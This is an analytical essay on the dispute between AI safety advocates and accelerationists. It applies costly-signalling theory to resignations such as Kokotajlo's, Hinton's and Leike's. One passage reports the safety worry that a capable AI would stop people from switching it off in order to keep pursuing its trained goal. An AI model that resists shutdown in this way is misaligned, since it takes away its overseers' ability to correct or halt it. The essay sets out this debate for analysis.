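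Brennan makes a similar complaint about Torres's treatment of the safety camp. A debate can rest on premises that many participants reject. For example, an effective altruist may accept the arguments for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Torres has replied that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists, but that doesn't cover someone who works on AI and rejects the rest. Brennan adds that most people who accept some of these ideas stop before the strangest ones, though they can seldom give a principled reason for stopping where they do. Some try to prevent engineered pandemics and also spend a fifth of their salaries on malaria nets.

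The fear of AI also doesn't depend on caring about trillions of unborn people. Those who hold it generally expect advanced AI long before 2100, so someone who cared only about people alive today would still have reason to worry. Brennan therefore thinks that Torres and the longtermists are really disagreeing about facts when they argue over priorities. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years. This is a good answer to the claim that a cosmic ideology produces the fear, but it doesn't refute what Torres says about the leading longtermists, who did write hopefully about posthuman successors.

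Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on what the law should do next.

### The accelerationists' own account

Andreessen sees his disagreement with safety advocates as more than a difference in optimism. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, like any other technology. He calls the idea that it will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that living things evolved a drive to survive and machines did not, so AI wants nothing and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, because the people who hold it can't say what evidence would prove them wrong, and he compares them to past apocalyptic cults.

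Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about what sort of thing people are building. Yudkowsky expects the machine to have goals of its own, while Andreessen says it won't have any. They would still disagree if both were equally optimistic, because an optimist with Yudkowsky's picture of the future would say that the machine will have its own goals and that they will turn out to be kind.

The main disagreement is over whether a system has to be alive, or want things as animals do, to be dangerous. A chess program beats people without any desire to win. Safety advocates fear that a far more capable program would pursue whatever goal its training had given it, also without desire, and would stop people from switching it off because that would interfere with the goal. Andreessen's argument from evolution doesn't rebut this concern. His complaint about evidence is better, since a theory that predicts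 good behaviour until catastrophe is hard to test beforehand.

Accelerationists also object to the idea that anyone should be in charge of the future. Verdon and his colleague argue that no regulator can know enough about a complex system to steer it. Andreessen makes the objection more angrily. Fortune (2023) described his manifesto as mainly a political and economic defence of endless growth and libertarian capitalism, and quoted its attack on credentialed experts "playing God with everyone else's lives". Someone could share that objection and still think AI fairly dangerous.

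The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes, as 404 Media noted, and treats it, "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for a single long campaign against technology. Torres groups accelerationists with effective altruists, far from AI ethics, while Andreessen groups safety advocates with ethicists, far from himself. Each puts their two opponents together, and people often find their opponents hard to tell apart, which is a reason to be wary of both groupings.

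Andreessen has a financial motive to call AI harmless, so his essay can't establish that he is sincere. It does show that a person can argue for acceleration without relying on Verdon's thermodynamic arguments or expecting machines to take humanity's place.

### The argument from cost

These differences would hardly matter if the warnings were a sales pitch. People who think the warnings are sincere reply that a sales pitch would not explain why the fear is longstanding or why some who voice it have made sacrifices for it.

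Fear of AGI is older than the AI companies. Yudkowsky was writing about its dangers well before Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010. Altman published his own warning in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI opened, when he had no model to sell. The AI companies therefore did not invent the danger as advertising, although a company could still use an existing fear that way.

The same history makes it harder to answer the charge that safety advocates helped start the race. If Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", as Justen writes, then their sincere fear led them to create another competitor.

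Companies that scorn the warnings have also done very well. If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect every AI company to use it, but most heads of the largest technology companies did not, with Musk the conspicuous exception. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to about $3.4 trillion in the two years after the release of ChatGPT.

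Nvidia is a poor comparison, though, because it sells chips to rival laboratories and profits whichever of them the public finds most impressive. Meta and the French company Mistral are better comparisons, because they build their own models and have not used the threat of extinction to promote them. Even so, one company might profit from a reputation for caution because its rivals lack one. The comparison refutes the theory that the technology industry as a whole promotes the fear, but it doesn't rule out that two or three laboratories do.

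The timing of the warnings is also evidence that they weren't a fundraising tactic, since a company that raised money on fear would presumably talk most about extinction when it was looking for investors. In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good life could be if AI went well. Altman's tone also became more optimistic. Shortly before his board dismissed him in November 2023, he said that he didn't think humanity would go extinct and that it was heading for "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction.

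Altman's statements fit cynical and sincere explanations about equally well. A cynic who had used fear to attract his first backers would stop once he had plenty of money and regulators had begun to take an interest. A sincere man might also change his mind as he learned more about the technology, or say less about his fears on the advice of lawyers.

The argument is weaker against the theory of regulatory capture. People who believe the warnings often cite Google, OpenAI and Meta's opposition to SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed, as evidence that the industry does not really want regulation. But that bill was aimed at the developers of the most expensive models. In Yandle's terms, a bootlegger would oppose a law that restrained him and still lobby for one that shut down his competitors.

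The argument from costly commitments is most persuasive about people with nothing to sell. Bengio stayed in academia when technology companies were hiring many of his colleagues. Hinton left Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, was ready to lose millions of dollars in company shares to speak freely. The advertising theory can't easily explain why anyone who was only pretending to be afraid would give up so much to promote a company he had just left.

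But such sacrifices are evidence only about the people who make them, so Kokotajlo's are not evidence that Altman is sincere. Defenders of the companies point out that the companies have also made sacrifices by delaying models and funding safety research. Those are harder to interpret because customers also prefer reliable products, so the companies may have had commercial motives.

Evidence of sincerity also doesn't answer the other critics. Torres already thinks that these people believe what they say. Molly White complains in *Effective obfuscation* that the whole debate draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now, and that objection would be just as strong however much the doomers had sacrificed for their beliefs.

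### Tegmark's two camps

Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) attributes the industry's divisions to conflicting worldviews as well as competing interests. It describes opinion in Silicon Valley as a spectrum with accelerationists at one end. Max Tegmark thinks the most important division on this spectrum is within the safety community. He made the case in October 2025, the same week his Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

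*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, quotes his definitions of two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable or to bring tyranny or extinction.

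Tegmark's main evidence is which statements each camp's members have signed. Members of both camps, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 call for a prohibition, and none did. He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company may not sell until independent experts have judged them safe.

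If this is right, several of the critics' charges fit Camp A much better than Camp B. Torres blames the race on the belief that someone will build AGI anyway, so it should be someone careful, which is almost exactly Camp A's position. White, too, says safety advocates think AGI is inevitable and want to develop it slowly. Someone in Camp B who has never funded or worked for a laboratory can fairly say that neither description applies to them. Some people have changed camps, however, as Tallinn seems to have done after investing in Anthropic.

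Tegmark's distinction is a weaker answer to the worldview argument. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* recasts the Camp B position as a plan to stop the race by international agreement and then "safely build aligned superintelligence later". Torres would reply that this plan has the same goal and only takes longer to reach it. Tegmark is more guarded. He says it remains controversial whether anyone can ever build superintelligence to an adequate standard of safety, and he thinks that powerful but controllable tools could deliver most of the benefits in the meantime.

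Several people who replied to Tegmark disliked being asked to choose. One worried that talking about sides would entrench them. Another answered that the two groups were trying to do opposite things, one of which he expected to kill everyone he loved, and that using a single label for both had obscured this. A third held both positions. He wanted to try for global coordination while preparing for its failure, and he did not think that a relatively responsible developer should stop alone.

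An OpenAI employee explained why he would not sign the call for a prohibition. He wrote that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to separate work on it from work on AI in general, and that a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Tegmark replied that lawmakers usually settle definitions after the public has decided it wants a ban, but he had no comparable answer to the concern about secrecy. Refusing to sign is therefore weak evidence of wanting to race, since a person may fear superintelligence and also think a prohibition would make it more dangerous.

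*Plan 1 and Plan 2* goes further and denies that the two approaches conflict. One group tries to stop the race and the other tries to make superintelligence go well if the race can't be stopped, so a sensible person could support both. Its author thinks the second approach gets far more money, so even people who doubt the first should want more spent on the first. A commenter replied that the two approaches do trade off directly, because someone who believes the most careful laboratory has to win will want that laboratory to go faster.

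The rest of the discussion was about motives. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that some people in the laboratories may have wanted status first and found the argument for racing afterwards. One commenter listed ten biases that might lead people to the same position, including a desire for wealth, a wish to feel in control of great events and a fear of looking weird in front of friends. But he also reported long conversations with people who had followed every step of the argument that alignment is hard and still did not believe it, and who seemed to him sincere.

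He listed the points on which such people remained unpersuaded. Most were technical, such as whether an AI's abilities would suddenly leap ahead, or whether developers could simply stop at a level they knew how to control. But the list also included the idea that whatever replaced humanity might have moral value of its own, as "a pretty interesting successor species". Torres and Shear both associate that idea with the founders of e/acc, but here it was also unsettled among people debating how to keep AI safe.

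## What a costly action can show, and what each view predicts

A frightened researcher and a salesman can both say, in the same words, that AI might kill everyone. A long conversation may help a listener tell them apart, but some people can lie convincingly at length. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in job applicants who exaggerate their talents and governments that exaggerate their willingness to fight. They look for acts that are worthwhile for an honest person but not for a dishonest one.

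### Diplomas and threats of war

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and may need months to find out after hiring her. But the employer can see whether she has a diploma. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a diploma would be evidence of her productivity, even if she had learned nothing useful in earning it.

In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will get either exactly y* units or none, since any other amount adds cost without raising their pay. A less productive applicant gets 1 if she doesn't study and 2 − y* if she does, so she won't study if y* is more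 than 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − y*/2 if she studies, so she will study if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer finds that his educated workers are more productive, so he has no reason to change his policy.

The sorting depends on education costing one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive it was.

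Spence counted time and unpleasantness as costs, along with money. He also pointed out that job applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. Someone who quits an AI company because her work keeps her awake may not intend to signal anything, but her resignation is still evidence of what she believes.

A government that threatens war has the same problem as the applicant, because its rival knows it might be bluffing. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. She can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. Or she can tie her hands by making sure her own public will punish her if she backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who ties her hands incurs no penalty if she keeps her word, and Fearon found that leaders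 do better on average this way than by sinking costs, even though it makes war more likely. He was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't always hold in real crises.

Promises that require no sacrifice and bind nobody belong to neither category. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that an AI company can't show good intentions just by declaring them. A declaration becomes evidence only if companies that issue one reliably behave better than those that don't.

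### When a resignation shows conviction

A short inequality captures the idea. Suppose an act costs c, and a person gains b if others believe her because of it. Fame, donations, speaking invitations and the respect of friends all belong in b. A sincere person also gains v, the value to her of acting on her conviction. An insincere person will act only if b is at least as large as c, while a sincere person will act if b + v is at least as large as c. The act separates, meaning that only sincere people do it, when

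b < c ≤ b + v.

If sincere and insincere people both do it, the act pools, and an observer learns nothing from it.

Spence's diploma example fits this formula. An applicant gains 1 by passing for a productive worker, so b is 1. The diploma costs a less productive applicant y*, so c is y*. It costs a more productive applicant half as much, which is equivalent to giving her a private benefit of y*/2. The condition then becomes 1 < y* ≤ 2, which matches Spence's answer except that it includes 2, where the more productive applicant is indifferent.

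A hypothetical engineer at an AI company would forfeit $2 million of equity if she resigned and criticised her employer in public. If people believed her, she would gain $0.5 million from sources such as fellowships and paid talks. If she is sincere, it is also worth $3 million to her to warn people and stop helping with work that she thinks may kill them. Resigning would leave an insincere engineer $1.5 million worse off, so she would stay. A sincere one would gain $3.5 million in total and end up $1.5 million better off, so she would resign. Her choice therefore shows whether she is sincere, because 0.5 < 2 ≤ 3.5.

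Suppose leaving would also bring the engineer a $5 million opportunity, such as shares in a new company. The insincere engineer would now come out $3.5 million ahead and the sincere one $6.5 million ahead. Both would resign, so resigning would no longer distinguish them, even though each would still have given up $2 million. Any opportunity worth more than $1.5 million would be enough to make the insincere engineer leave. An observer therefore has to find out what a person gained by leaving as well as what she lost. This is especially hard when someone leaves one AI company to found another, because the new shares may turn out to be worth nothing or a great deal.

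The relevant figures are the ones the engineer expected when she decided to leave. If her old company's shares later rise tenfold, her sacrifice will look ten times larger than the one she chose to make. If the company goes bankrupt, she will seem to have given up nothing, though she had no way of knowing it would fail.

Her fears may also make the money worth less to her. Someone who thinks the world may end within ten years has less use for shares that she can't sell until the ninth year. This makes leaving easier for a believer than for a fraud, much as studying is easier for the more productive applicants in Spence's model. The difference helps distinguish believers from frauds, but it also means that a believer may consider her sacrifice smaller than the public does.

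Wealth matters in a similar way. $2 million may be nearly all an engineer has, but it is only 0.1% of the fortune of a founder worth $2 billion.

In this example, leaving the job gives an observer reason to believe that an engineer is sincere. Staying is much weaker evidence, and gives no good reason to think she is insincere. If the equity were worth $4 million, even the sincere engineer would stay, because leaving would be worth only $3.5 million to her. With the equity at its original $2 million, a colleague who was just as sincere but valued acting on her conviction at $1 million would stay too. Another colleague might think that her safety research made the company's models less dangerous. Her v would be negative, because leaving would mean giving up a chance to prevent the disaster she feared.

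A signal can also become less informative over time. If donors and journalists begin to reward people for resigning from AI companies, b rises, and once it passes $2 million the insincere engineer will resign too. Rosenstock lists this as one of the problems in designing signals for AI companies, because people who know that an act earns trust have a reason to perform it without the intentions that made it trustworthy. An early resignation, made when nobody knows how the public will react, should therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than one made after others have been rewarded for resigning.

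A separating act is harder to find for an accelerationist whose investments would gain from the policies she believes in. Suppose an investor gives $10 million to a campaign against AI regulation and expects it to raise the value of her holdings by $15 million. She would make the gift whether or not she believed that faster AI would save lives. She may well believe it, but the gift can't show that she does. A safety advocate with the same holdings who paid for a campaign in favour of regulation would lose the $10 million and perhaps some of the value of her holdings too. Her spending would therefore be better evidence of her beliefs than the investor's gift, even if the two are equally sincere.

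### Four ways to pay

Fearon's distinction between sunk costs and tied hands leaves out two possibilities. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in two respects at once. A sender pays a sunk cost now and whatever happens, whereas she pays for tied hands later and only if she breaks her word. But she could also pay later whatever happens, or pay now and recover the money by keeping her word. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four mechanisms to AI:

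- Tying hands: the sender will pay a price only if she breaks her word. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start and can't get the money back. A large investment in facilities for testing AI is an example.
- Installment costs: the sender commits herself to paying in the future, whether or not anyone challenges her. An example is a system that keeps account of how data centres use their AI chips, which someone has to go on running.
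- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can offset the cost later by doing what she said she would. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand.

Most real acts combine several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in a foreign country, which is expensive to build and to maintain, so it involves both sunk and installment costs. An engineer who resigns in protest may lose her equity at once and earn a lower salary for years. If she has publicly called her employer reckless, she has also tied her hands, because she would look foolish if she asked for her job back. Retraining beforehand for a new career would be a reducible cost, because it would benefit her only if she left. Quek compares this to packing one's bags before threatening to move out.

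CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs, but a large AI company may gain from them. If a $20 million licence keeps out a start-up that would have taken $100 million of its business, the company gains $80 million overall. In the model's terms, the regulatory capture theory holds that the benefit b exceeds the cost c, so companies pool by supporting the licence whether or not they are sincerely concerned about safety.

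Quek tested whether the four mechanisms persuade people. In December 2017, he told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one mechanism and one level of cost, on a scale from 0 for a free threat to 10 for an extremely costly one. Participants then rated how likely Country X was to carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

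| Mechanism | Threat with a cost of 0 | Threat with a cost of 2 | Threat with a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a cheap threat was no more convincing than a free one. The cheap threats scored slightly lower, but the differences could have been chance. Quek suggests that observers may take a small cost as a sign that the person who chose it was unwilling to pay a large one. Reducible costs were the exception, perhaps because participants could see that Country X would want its money back. Installment costs were the least persuasive, since even the difference between a free threat and a very expensive one could have been chance. Participants may have discounted costs that Country X had not yet paid.

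The experiments used imaginary countries and stated the costs, whereas people in the AI dispute usually have to guess them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official could easily misjudge how much a company had given up. The experiments also measured what people believed, not whether those beliefs were true. An audience that knew about the engineer's lost equity but not her new shares would believe her in both versions of the example, but would have no good reason to in the version where she receives the shares.

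Refusing to make a binding commitment is not necessarily a sign of bad faith either. The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that governments could make their threats credible by leaving themselves no choice but to carry them out, and generations of scholars came to think that governments do this. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments mostly avoid tying their hands because they may then have to fight the wrong war. An AI company might similarly refuse a binding limit because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, adds that a developer may be unable to prove that its work is harmless without revealing information that would compromise its security or intellectual property. But a company acting in bad faith could give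 the same reasons.

A promise can also become less credible over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. First, the advantages of breaking a promise may grow until they outweigh any penalty the United States has accepted for breaking it. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the technology and then attack. Second, intentions change, because new officials take over or because power changes the old ones, so rivals would have reason to worry even if the government was sincere when it made the promise.

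Both difficulties also apply to companies. Suppose a company promises not to train models above a certain size, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. If larger models would bring in only $200 million, a cynical company will keep the promise. If three years later they would bring in $20 billion, a cynical company will break it, and only a company that values its convictions at $19 billion or more will keep it. Making the promise was weak evidence of sincerity, since sincere and cynical companies could both afford to make it, but keeping it when that means giving up $20 billion would be strong evidence. The best evidence of a company's sincerity is therefore likely to come years after the announcement.

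### Why sacrifice can't show that worldviews differ

In the 1650s the Russian Orthodox Church reformed some of its rites and told believers to cross themselves with three fingers instead of two. The Old Believers refused. The authorities burned one of their leaders, the priest Avvakum, at the stake in 1682, and thousands of Old Believers burned themselves to death rather than submit. Nobody could reasonably doubt their sincerity, but they worshipped the same God as their persecutors, read the same scriptures and expected the same Last Judgment.

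The Old Believers would have objected to this description, since many of them thought the reformed church served the Antichrist, which to them was an enormous difference. But people in the middle of a dispute often misjudge how much they have in common with their opponents, and their willingness to suffer for their position doesn't show how large the difference is.

The same is true of the engineer. In the model, v depends on how much she fears a disaster and how much good she thinks she will do by leaving, but not on what she hopes will happen if there is no disaster. One engineer may want a galaxy full of digital minds and fear that a careless laboratory will ruin that future. Another may want her grandchildren to live ordinary human lives. If each values acting on her fear at $3 million, both will give up the $2 million. Their resignations distinguish them from someone who only pretends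 to be afraid, but don't show which future each of them wants.

Spence described a version of this problem when he wrote that a qualification may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost can depend on one ability and be unrelated to another. If clever people can earn a diploma more easily, an employer can use it to identify clever applicants, but not kind ones.

We can calculate this limit exactly with Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of an explanation. Suppose there are three possible explanations of why someone campaigns for limits on AI. She may have a commercial interest in the campaign. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation* gives reason to suspect this, since it describes the two camps' philosophies as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. She may fear AI but share the accelerationists'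 worldview, as Torres believes. Or there may be a real divide between her worldview and theirs. One person can have several motives, but for simplicity we assume that only one explanation is true and give each a probability of one third.

The campaigner then does something costly. Suppose the probability of her doing so is 0.05 if she has only a commercial interest. It is above zero because people miscalculate and sometimes have hidden reasons, such as a quarrel with a manager. Suppose it is 0.6 if she is sincere, whichever worldview she has. It is below 1 because financial obligations, such as a mortgage, can stop sincere people from acting. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each new probability is the starting probability multiplied by the probability of the act in that case, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.4167.

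| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the act | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.04 |
| Shared worldview | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.2000 | 0.48 |
| Real divide | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.2000 | 0.48 |

The act almost rules out a purely commercial motive, but the other two explanations are still equally likely. A second act with the same probabilities would reduce the probability of the commercial explanation to about 0.003 and leave the others at about 0.498 each, and more such acts would not make either of those two more likely than the other. If an outside offer made the act attractive to an insincere person too, so that its probability was 0.6 under all three explanations, each explanation would stay at one third.

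The rule also explains why two reasonable observers can watch the same sacrifices for years without getting closer to agreement. Someone who began by thinking a shared worldview four times as likely as a real divide will still think so after any number of resignations. He may stop suspecting that the campaigners are frauds, but Torres never accused them of fraud.

Breaking the tie requires an act that is more likely under one worldview than under the other. Suppose the campaigner becomes convinced that engineers can build superintelligence safely, but still sacrifices her standing among her friends to campaign against it. Someone who had opposed it only because of the danger would have little reason to do this. Assume the probability of her doing so is 0.05 under commercial interest, 0.1 under a shared worldview and 0.4 under a real divide. Updating the probabilities in the last column of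 the table with these figures raises the real divide to 0.79 and lowers the shared worldview to 0.20 and commercial interest to 0.01.

The act would still have to be costly. A longtermist who wanted religious allies might find it convenient to say that humanity should stay as it is, and she would give up very little by saying so. An act shows a difference in worldview only if it requires a sacrifice large enough to deter insincere people and serves a purpose for which people with the rival worldview wouldn't make that sacrifice.

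### The predictions

The table compares what the three views predict about the same conduct, and its last column marks the rows where they disagree. According to the strict form of the two-faces thesis, which is used here, the two camps differ in valence. According to the real-divide view, they differ over aims.

| Conduct | Commercial-interest view | Two-faces thesis | Real-divide view | Do the views disagree? |
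|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal sacrifice | Rare, and usually repaid by a better job or new shares | Common enough in both camps, since believers mean what they say | Common enough in both camps | In part: only the commercial-interest view differs |
| Political money | Follows the donor's investments | Goes to opposite sides of AI law, sometimes against the donor's investments | Goes to opposite sides of AI law, sometimes against the donor's investments | In part: only the commercial-interest view differs |
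| Alliances | Last as long as they are profitable | The camps fight over AI but unite against people who reject AGI altogether | Safety advocates form lasting alliances with people who reject AGI altogether, even if they lose old friends | Yes |
| Stances across issues | Change with what the person is selling | The camps agree on almost everything except technologies that might kill everyone | The camps also disagree where nobody fears extinction | Yes |
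| Self-imposed limits | Cheap, or harder on rivals, and abandoned when they become expensive | Sometimes costly, but they only delay AGI | Sometimes costly, and some would rule out certain futures for good | Yes, but only about permanent limits |
| Conduct once the estimated risk changes | Stays the same unless profits change | The camps come together | The camps stay apart | Yes |

Personal sacrifice and political spending are the most visible kinds of conduct, and they help test the commercial-interest view. That view would be hard to defend if people repeatedly gave up fortunes without compensation, or financed laws that would reduce the value of their own investments. But neither kind of conduct can be used to distinguish a real divide from a difference of valence.

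Alliances are somewhat better evidence, though people can work together for different reasons. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers both wanted liquor shops closed on Sunday, but their alliance wasn't evidence that they agreed about drinking. A longtermist who privately looks forward to machine successors might campaign alongside a conservative Christian who thinks they would be blasphemous. The alliance becomes informative when the Christian asks for something the longtermist wouldn't want even as a last resort, such as a permanent ban.

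The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence set conditions for lifting the prohibition, so signatories didn't have to choose between delaying superintelligence and ruling it out forever. Someone who hopes to build it in 30 years can sign, and so can someone who hopes the conditions will never be met. An observer may learn from the statement who wants to race now, but not whether a signatory hopes for superintelligence within the next century.

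The choice of issues matters when an observer compares stances across them. If the two-faces thesis is right, safety advocates should sound like accelerationists about housing, nuclear power and most medicine, but make exceptions for engineered viruses and other things that could kill a great many people. Bensinger and Shear described themselves this way. The real-divide view needs disagreements that fear of extinction can't explain. For instance, the camps might disagree about whether a company may build conscious, happy minds to replace humanity, or whether voters may reject a safe technology merely because they dislike it.

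Self-imposed limits usually leave the same ambiguity. A company that delays a model for six months of testing gives up money, which may show that it is sincere, but it would do the same whether it wanted AGI later or doubted that it wanted AGI at all. A company that bound itself never to build a certain kind of system, however safe, would give up the future that Torres says both camps want.

The last row is the most direct test of a difference of valence. If the camps disagree only about whether to expect good or ill from AGI, safety advocates who became convinced that it was safe should want it soon, and accelerationists who became convinced that it was deadly should want to wait. Yudkowsky's turn against the work he had once promoted fits this prediction well, since his opinion of the danger changed far more than his hopes for what AGI could bring if the danger were avoided. But this is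 a single case, and it only shows a change toward seeing AGI as dangerous.

Torres gives a reason to doubt that accelerationists would move as far. In Truthdig, Torres wrote that most of them would oppose government interference even if AGI did threaten humanity's existence, because they think the free market would handle the danger better. If so, the camps could agree about the risk and still want opposite laws. Torres could reply that the camps disagree here about means but want the same civilisation in the end, and that may be true. But Torres would then have to give up the stricter claim that they differ only over danger or timing, and could keep only the looser claim that they share a final goal.

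The test is also lopsided. If the camps stayed apart after agreeing about the risk, that would count against the view that they differ only in valence. If they came together, it wouldn't prove that they had shared a worldview all along, because a divide over facts can close when the facts become clear, though one over aims should survive. If Andreessen became convinced that AI can have goals of its own and might pursue them against people, he might well ask for a pause, but his earlier disagreement with Yudkowsky about what people were building would still have been real.

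Hostility between the camps can't count against the two-faces thesis. Torres called the disagreement a family dispute and rightly added that "family disputes can be vicious", so the thesis is compatible with insults, lost friendships and nine-figure campaign budgets. Such hostility isn't evidence for the thesis either, because strangers with nothing in common can also be vicious.

Evidence against the thesis would have to be conduct that a family dispute over danger wouldn't produce. For example, a safety advocate might keep paying to prevent AGI after concluding that it was safe. An accelerationist might support an expensive rule to keep people from being replaced, even though he thought their replacements would flourish. Or the camps might take opposite sides for years on questions that didn't affect anyone's survival. A few unusual individuals wouldn't be enough. Torres's claim is mainly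 about the people who set the goals and supply the money, so the founders and donors would have to behave this way, not only their followers.

Those who think the divide is real should also say what would show they are wrong. If leading safety advocates who stopped worrying about extinction regularly went to work for the companies they had opposed, and complained only that AGI was taking too long, the critics would have been right about them.

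## Careers and personal wealth given up

For years, people leaving OpenAI faced almost exactly the choice put to the hypothetical engineer, between $2 million and the freedom to criticise her employer. The company asked them to sign a promise not to disparage it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose Vox report Willison quotes, saw the agreement and found that it lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which Piper thought were probably worth millions of dollars.

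When they joined OpenAI, employees agreed to sign a release within 60 days of leaving or forfeit their shares, but the exit papers gave some of them only seven days. They could also sell their shares only through sales that OpenAI organised, so the company could punish critics by not inviting them.

Apparently everyone signed until the spring of 2024. Then Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, resigned and refused to sign.

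### The shares Kokotajlo was ready to lose

By his own account, the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. When asked to clarify, he said that giving it up left the family with $15 of every $100 it would otherwise have had, but that they were doing fine. He wanted to keep the right to criticise the company. He did not yet know what he would say, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

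Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement distinguishes real fear of AI from pretended fear better than any other act in the record. He could have left the company and kept his shares by signing, so all he gained by giving them up was the freedom to speak. Someone only pretending to be afraid would have signed. Kokotajlo had little reason to expect a reward for refusing, since nobody had tried it before and he was nervous about press attention.

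OpenAI eventually let him keep the shares. After Piper's report appeared in May 2024, Sam Altman replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported. But Altman had signed the incorporation papers that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

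Kokotajlo therefore risked most of his wealth but did not lose it, and accounts that he forfeited millions are wrong. This hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, because when he made the decision he described the shares as equity he "gave up", and he could not have known that a public outcry would let him keep them.

He did gain a reputation later. *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, introduces him as someone who refused to sign and promotes *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress he worked on. In June 2024, he and other current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop silencing staff who wanted to warn the public about risks. An accelerationist who valued free speech could support this modest demand.

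### Exits that cost less or paid more

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He signed the extinction statement later that month and the call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, so he has asked for much stronger policies than most people who resigned.

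But Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that researchers who left Google over safety had presumably vested their stock by then. He gave up a salary and a position near the end of his career, and he had little to gain because he was already one of the most famous scientists in his field. Since both the sacrifice and the reward were small, the inequality does not give a clear answer. His departure matters more for its effect on his later warnings, which could no longer advertise an employer's products.

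Jan Leike's case is closer to that of the engineer with an outside offer. He helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems and resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a fast-growing rival where he could do similar work and earn shares. He criticized his employer's priorities but did not call for a law.

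Leike's change of jobs is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere researcher with the same prospects would have moved too. His public criticism of OpenAI is somewhat stronger evidence. He could have left without it, and he spoke out while critics still faced possible financial losses under the company's exit terms. If those terms applied to him, he risked money, though nobody has published how much.

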